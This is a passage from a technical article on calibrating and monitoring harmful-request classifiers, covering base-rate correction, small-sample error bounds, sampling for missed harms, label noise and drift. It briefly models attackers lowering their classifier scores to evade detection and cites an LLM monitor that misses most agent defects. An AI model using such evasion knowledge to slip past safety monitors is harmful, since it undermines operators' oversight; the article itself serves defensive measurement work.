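### When the live base rate is unknown

The formula needs the live base rate, which the operator may not know. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled live scores. The operator first averages the uncorrected scores to get a rough base rate, then corrects every score for that rate and averages again to get a better estimate. The operator repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

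Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes and tested it on sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. When 10% of the cases belonged to the first class, the method estimated 14.7% on average. Correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true rate. The correction is still a standard baseline, for example in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026).

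An estimate that was too high by half did little damage there, but such an error does much more damage when the harm is rare. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method is sure to reach the true rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated. Even then, in the running example, an estimate from ten million requests, 100 of them harmful, would have a standard error of about 66 harmful requests. Most harmful requests have the same scores as many more benign ones, so unlabelled scores give little information about how many requests are harmful.

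### When harmful or benign requests look different

The correction assumes that scores for harmful requests are distributed the same way in the test set and in live traffic, and that the same is true of scores for benign requests. Saerens and colleagues consider this assumption natural if the developer chose the test examples only by their labels.

Developers often select test examples by content as well as by label. Le Folgoc and colleagues distinguish sampling by label, which changes only the base rate, from sampling by features, as when a medical dataset leaves out children. They add that doctors who assemble a balanced dataset may discard trivial or ambiguous cases. A misuse test set without ambiguous security questions would have the same flaw and would understate the false positive rate on live traffic.

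Attackers break the assumption by rewriting requests until they score lower, and new legitimate uses can break it too. Suppose a new kind of benign request makes up 1 in 10,000 live requests and scores just like the harmful ones. The method for estimating the base rate would then estimate about 1,100 harmful requests in the running example instead of 100.

Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, show how badly the assumption can fail. Their detectors of AI-written text all ranked an AI text above a human one at least 99% of the time on the paper's own test set. They then tried the detectors on student essays from other sources. Among the detectors trained in the standard way, the one with the lowest false positive rate flagged 91% of the human-written essays and 86% of the AI-written ones.

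A detector trained with a different objective flagged only 0.66% of the human essays and caught 84% of the AI ones. The standard detector had done slightly better on the student essays in the original test set. A school could not have told from the original test results which detector to avoid, even after correcting for the base rate.

If only the base rate has changed, the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a benign one stays the same. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that a different value on live traffic therefore rules out the simple correction. An equal value doesn't prove that the correction is valid. Calculating the value for live traffic requires labelled harmful requests from that traffic.

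The benign half of the assumption is easier to check, because nearly all live requests are benign. The scores of unlabelled traffic should have almost the same distribution as the benign scores in the test set. In the running example, about 7.3% of live requests should score above 1.46. If 15% do, the benign requests have changed.

### A published cutoff at a lower base rate

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that detects malicious speech to voice assistants, such as attempts to extract a password. The paper sets the cutoff at 0.2, which maximised F1 on 947 validation clips, 300 of them malicious. At that cutoff, it reports an F1 of 0.988, a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.15% on a test set with the same proportion of malicious clips. The next table applies that recall and false positive rate to rarer attacks.

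| Share of malicious clips | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in 947 (test set) | 99.7% | 0.988 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 0.92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.013 |

Ranjan and colleagues take the precision to mean that the model is right 99.66% of the time when it labels a clip malicious. That is true only for traffic in which almost a third of the clips are malicious. If one clip in 10,000 is malicious, about 15 out of 16 flags are wrong.

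These figures also depend on live speech resembling the test clips, which voice actors recorded in studios. Four of the seven malicious clips that the classifier missed had significant background noise, and the one safe clip that it flagged had two people talking at once. Both are common outside a studio. Ranjan and colleagues warn about noise, phone compression and attackers who change their methods.

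### How little a small test set proves

The false positive rate of 0.15% comes from one flagged clip out of 647 safe ones. Even a test with no false alarms can be consistent with a wide range of true rates.

In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. In three of the six categories, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English messages, but Tuzhykov reports that the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%.

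That limit comes from the Wilson interval, which includes every rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is f, the share of flags in a sample of n harmless messages has a standard error of √[f(1−f)/n]. The 95% interval keeps every f that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. When the observed share is zero, this means

f ≤ 1.96 × √[f(1−f)/n]

Squaring both sides and dividing by f gives f ≤ 3.84(1−f)/n, which rearranges to

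f ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

With n = 116, the limit on the false positive rate is 3.2%. At that rate, the system would flag 320,000 of every ten million benign requests. Even on a platform where one request in a hundred is harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct.

Solving the formula for sample size gives the number of requests needed to rule out a given false-alarm rate. The last column is for a system whose false-alarm rate is half the one being ruled out, which takes four times as many requests.

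| False positive rate to rule out | Benign requests needed with no flags | Benign requests needed with flags at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 380 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,800 | 15,000 |
| 0.05% | 7,700 | 31,000 |
| 0.00066% (F1 cutoff in the running example) | 580,000 | 2.3 million |

An operator therefore needs about 7,700 benign requests, none of them flagged, to show a rate below 0.05%. The earlier calculation for limits on false alarms gave about 6,000 because it put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between the two ends. The third column is more realistic for planning. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.05% would flag about four of the 7,700 requests.

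The voice classifier flagged one of 647 benign clips, which gives an interval of 0.03% to 0.87% for its false positive rate. If one clip in 10,000 is malicious, the classifier's precision could be between about 1% and 27%.

The test set is also too small to compare cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.7, the classifier flagged no safe clips and caught 94% of the malicious ones. Its F1 was 0.971, lower than at a cutoff of 0.2. On traffic with one malicious clip in 10,000, F1 at the 0.7 cutoff could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97, depending on the false positive rate, which 647 clips are too few to measure.

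The same problem affects a developer who tries to avoid the balanced-data mistake by measuring recall and the false positive rate on a balanced test set, then calculating F1 with the live base rate. Suppose the test set has 5,000 benign requests from the running example, and the highest score among them is 3.54. Every cutoff above 3.54 appears to have no false positives, so the developer picks one just above it and expects an F1 of about 0.46. On live traffic, that cutoff would flag about 2,000 benign requests, and F1 would be 0.03.

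Recall has its own margin of error, which depends only on the number of harmful examples. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics*, stress that a large test set can still provide little information about a rare class, and that this uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers. In Tuzhykov's results, for example, the service caught 94% of the harmful messages written by Claude, but only 19 of 28 (68%) written by Qwen, a model that had produced very little of the test set. The interval for the Qwen figure is wide, from 49% to 82%, but it still suggests that recall on unfamiliar text is lower than the headline figure.

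### Finding the requests that the system missed

Precision is easier to check than recall on live traffic, because the operator only has to label flagged items. Meta does this for Facebook and Instagram by reviewing samples of the content it has acted against. Recall also depends on the harmful requests that the system let through, which are hard to find. At the cutoff of 3.09, the running example has 54 misses among almost ten million unflagged requests, so a reviewer labeling a random sample of unflagged requests would find about one miss per 185,000.

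Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the number of random labels needed to estimate recall r with a standard error of w:

labels needed = r(1 − r) / (w² × π)

Estimating a recall of 46% with a standard error of five percentage points takes a random sample of about ten million items when the base rate is 1 in 100,000.

A better method is to label a larger share of the requests that are likely to be harmful, then correct for the oversampling. The operator divides the unflagged requests into bands by score and labels a sample from each. If the sample covers one in seven requests in a band, each miss found there counts as seven. The table shows what to expect from 100,000 labels split equally between four bands.

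| Score band | Unflagged requests | True misses | Misses expected in the sample | Each one found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.09 | 52,000 | 23 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 165,000 | 15 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.36 million | 14 | 0.25 | 54 |
| Below 1 | 8.41 million | 2 | 0.007 | 337 |

The sample should contain about 13 misses, compared with an average of about 0.5 in 100,000 requests labelled at random. But the estimate of the total number of misses improves much less. Its standard error falls from 73 to 40, which is about what the operator would get by labelling 330,000 requests at random.

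Most of the remaining error comes from the two lowest bands. About three in four samples contain no misses from either band, and the operator then estimates recall at about 55% on average, when it is actually 46%. In the other samples, each miss found in these bands adds at least 54 to the estimated number of misses. The operator can measure harmful requests that score just below the cutoff fairly well, but learns little about those the classifier scores as ordinary.

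*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times its risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. Each labelled item is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the score affects the precision of the estimate but doesn't bias it.

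In three policy areas, this produced 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues also found in simulations that relying too much on the score makes the estimate less precise. Weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with weighting by views alone, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. This happens because the sample then contains very few low-scoring items, and any violation among them has a very large weight.

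Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the sampling as labels come in, so it can sample more of the kinds of requests where misses turn up. A second classifier that makes different mistakes would also help, because it would pick out some requests that the first one scores as ordinary.

*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes another Pinterest method, which uses a sample labelled once to find the share of violations in each score band, then estimates later rates from the number of items in each band, without new labels. This saves a lot of labelling for fairly common content, but it would not work for the harms in the running example. If the number of harmful requests doubled from 100 to 200, the estimate would rise by only about 2, because the extra requests would hardly change the size of any band.

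### Errors in the labels

So far, the labels have been perfect. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of benign requests as harmful. If they labelled all ten million requests in the running example, they would produce 10,000 false harmful labels, 100 times the number of truly harmful requests. The classifier's recall measured against these labels would be about 0.6% instead of 46%, because it would rightly let most of the mislabelled requests through.

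The effect is large even for much more common conditions. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a perfect diagnostic model for a disease that 10% of patients have. When the labels wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as ill, the model appeared to catch only about 53% of cases.

Labelling errors also distort estimates of how common a harm is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change these numbers. If its method wrongly counted 0.005% of ordinary messages as showing signs of psychosis or mania, false positives would make up half of the 0.01% estimate.

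There is a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that act as labellers:

true rate = (measured rate − labeller's false positive rate) / (labeller's recall − labeller's false positive rate)

For rare harms, the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose the labeller catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly labels 0.101% of benign ones, but the operator believes its false positive rate is 0.1%. The correction then gives about 211 harmful requests in ten million when the true number is 100. The operator would need about ten million benign requests with reliable labels to estimate the false positive rate to within 1% of its value.

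A labeller that misses harm causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked AI agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. If such a labeller reports no harm, the correction has no detected cases to work from, and only independent labels from people can put a limit on the true rate.

Rechecking every positive label helps more than applying the formula. In the sample of 100,000 requests from score bands, a 0.1% labeling error rate produces about 100 false positive labels alongside the 13 true misses, and experts can check them all. Without that check, the 25 false positive labels in the lowest band would count as about 8,400 misses. Labeling errors matter less among the flagged requests, where a 0.1% error rate on 10,000 benign flags adds only about 10 false labels.

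Experts will not settle every case. Dobi and colleagues find that false positives are usually borderline content and rarely harmless, so a second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake. In OpenAI's study, mental health clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model response was desirable. For borderline requests, a more detailed written policy may reduce errors more than further reviews would.

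### Signs that a cutoff needs resetting

The number of flags is the easiest thing to monitor, but it doesn't show every kind of change. In the table, the cutoff stays at 3.09 and one feature of the running example changes at a time.

| Change | Total flags | Harmful requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,046 | 46 | 0.46% |
| Benign scores rise by 0.1 | 14,000 | 46 | 0.33% |
| Harmful requests double | 10,093 | 93 | 0.92% |
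| Attackers lower their scores by 1 | 10,014 | 14 | 0.14% |

The total number of flags varies by about 100 through chance alone, which is enough to hide a doubling of misuse or a successful new way of evading the classifier. Even a small shift in benign scores changes the total noticeably. A jump in flags therefore usually means that benign traffic has changed, and an operator with a limit on false alarms should recalculate the cutoff from recent traffic.

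The operator has to label flagged requests regularly to notice the other two changes. Even then, a fall from 46 harmful flags to 14 could mean either that harmful requests have become 70% rarer or that attackers have learned to score lower. With a cost ratio of 10,000, the best cutoff rises from 2.27 to 2.67 in the first case and falls to 2.15 in the second. Misses from the score-band samples, user reports and reviews of whole accounts can help show which happened.

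Pinterest compares weekly averages and alerts staff when the rate of violations changes by more than sampling error can explain. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can detect changes of 5% to 6.5%. When violations are rare, label errors mostly raise the measured rate, so the team relabels the same items and has experts check the most influential ones before accepting a rise as real. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, by Dobi and colleagues' formula, the same approach with 100,000 random labels a day would reliably detect only increases of about 150% or more from one week to the next.

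Changes to the software can matter as much as changes in traffic. During Tuzhykov's study, the vendor released new versions almost daily. One release changed only the layer that handles the model's inputs and outputs. After that release, the service caught 94.3% of the harmful test cases, up from 90.5%, and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones, up from 1.6%. The later test run also gave the service more information about most messages, but recall rose even more on the messages sent exactly as before. An operator can detect such changes by scoring a fixed set of old requests after every update, including updates to the main model if the classifier is a probe on that model's internal state.

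That comparison has to allow for noise. In three identical runs on the same version, the decision differed between runs for 3.2% of Tuzhykov's cases. A few changed decisions after an update are therefore normal, but if decisions shift consistently in one direction, the operator should set the cutoff again on the new scores.
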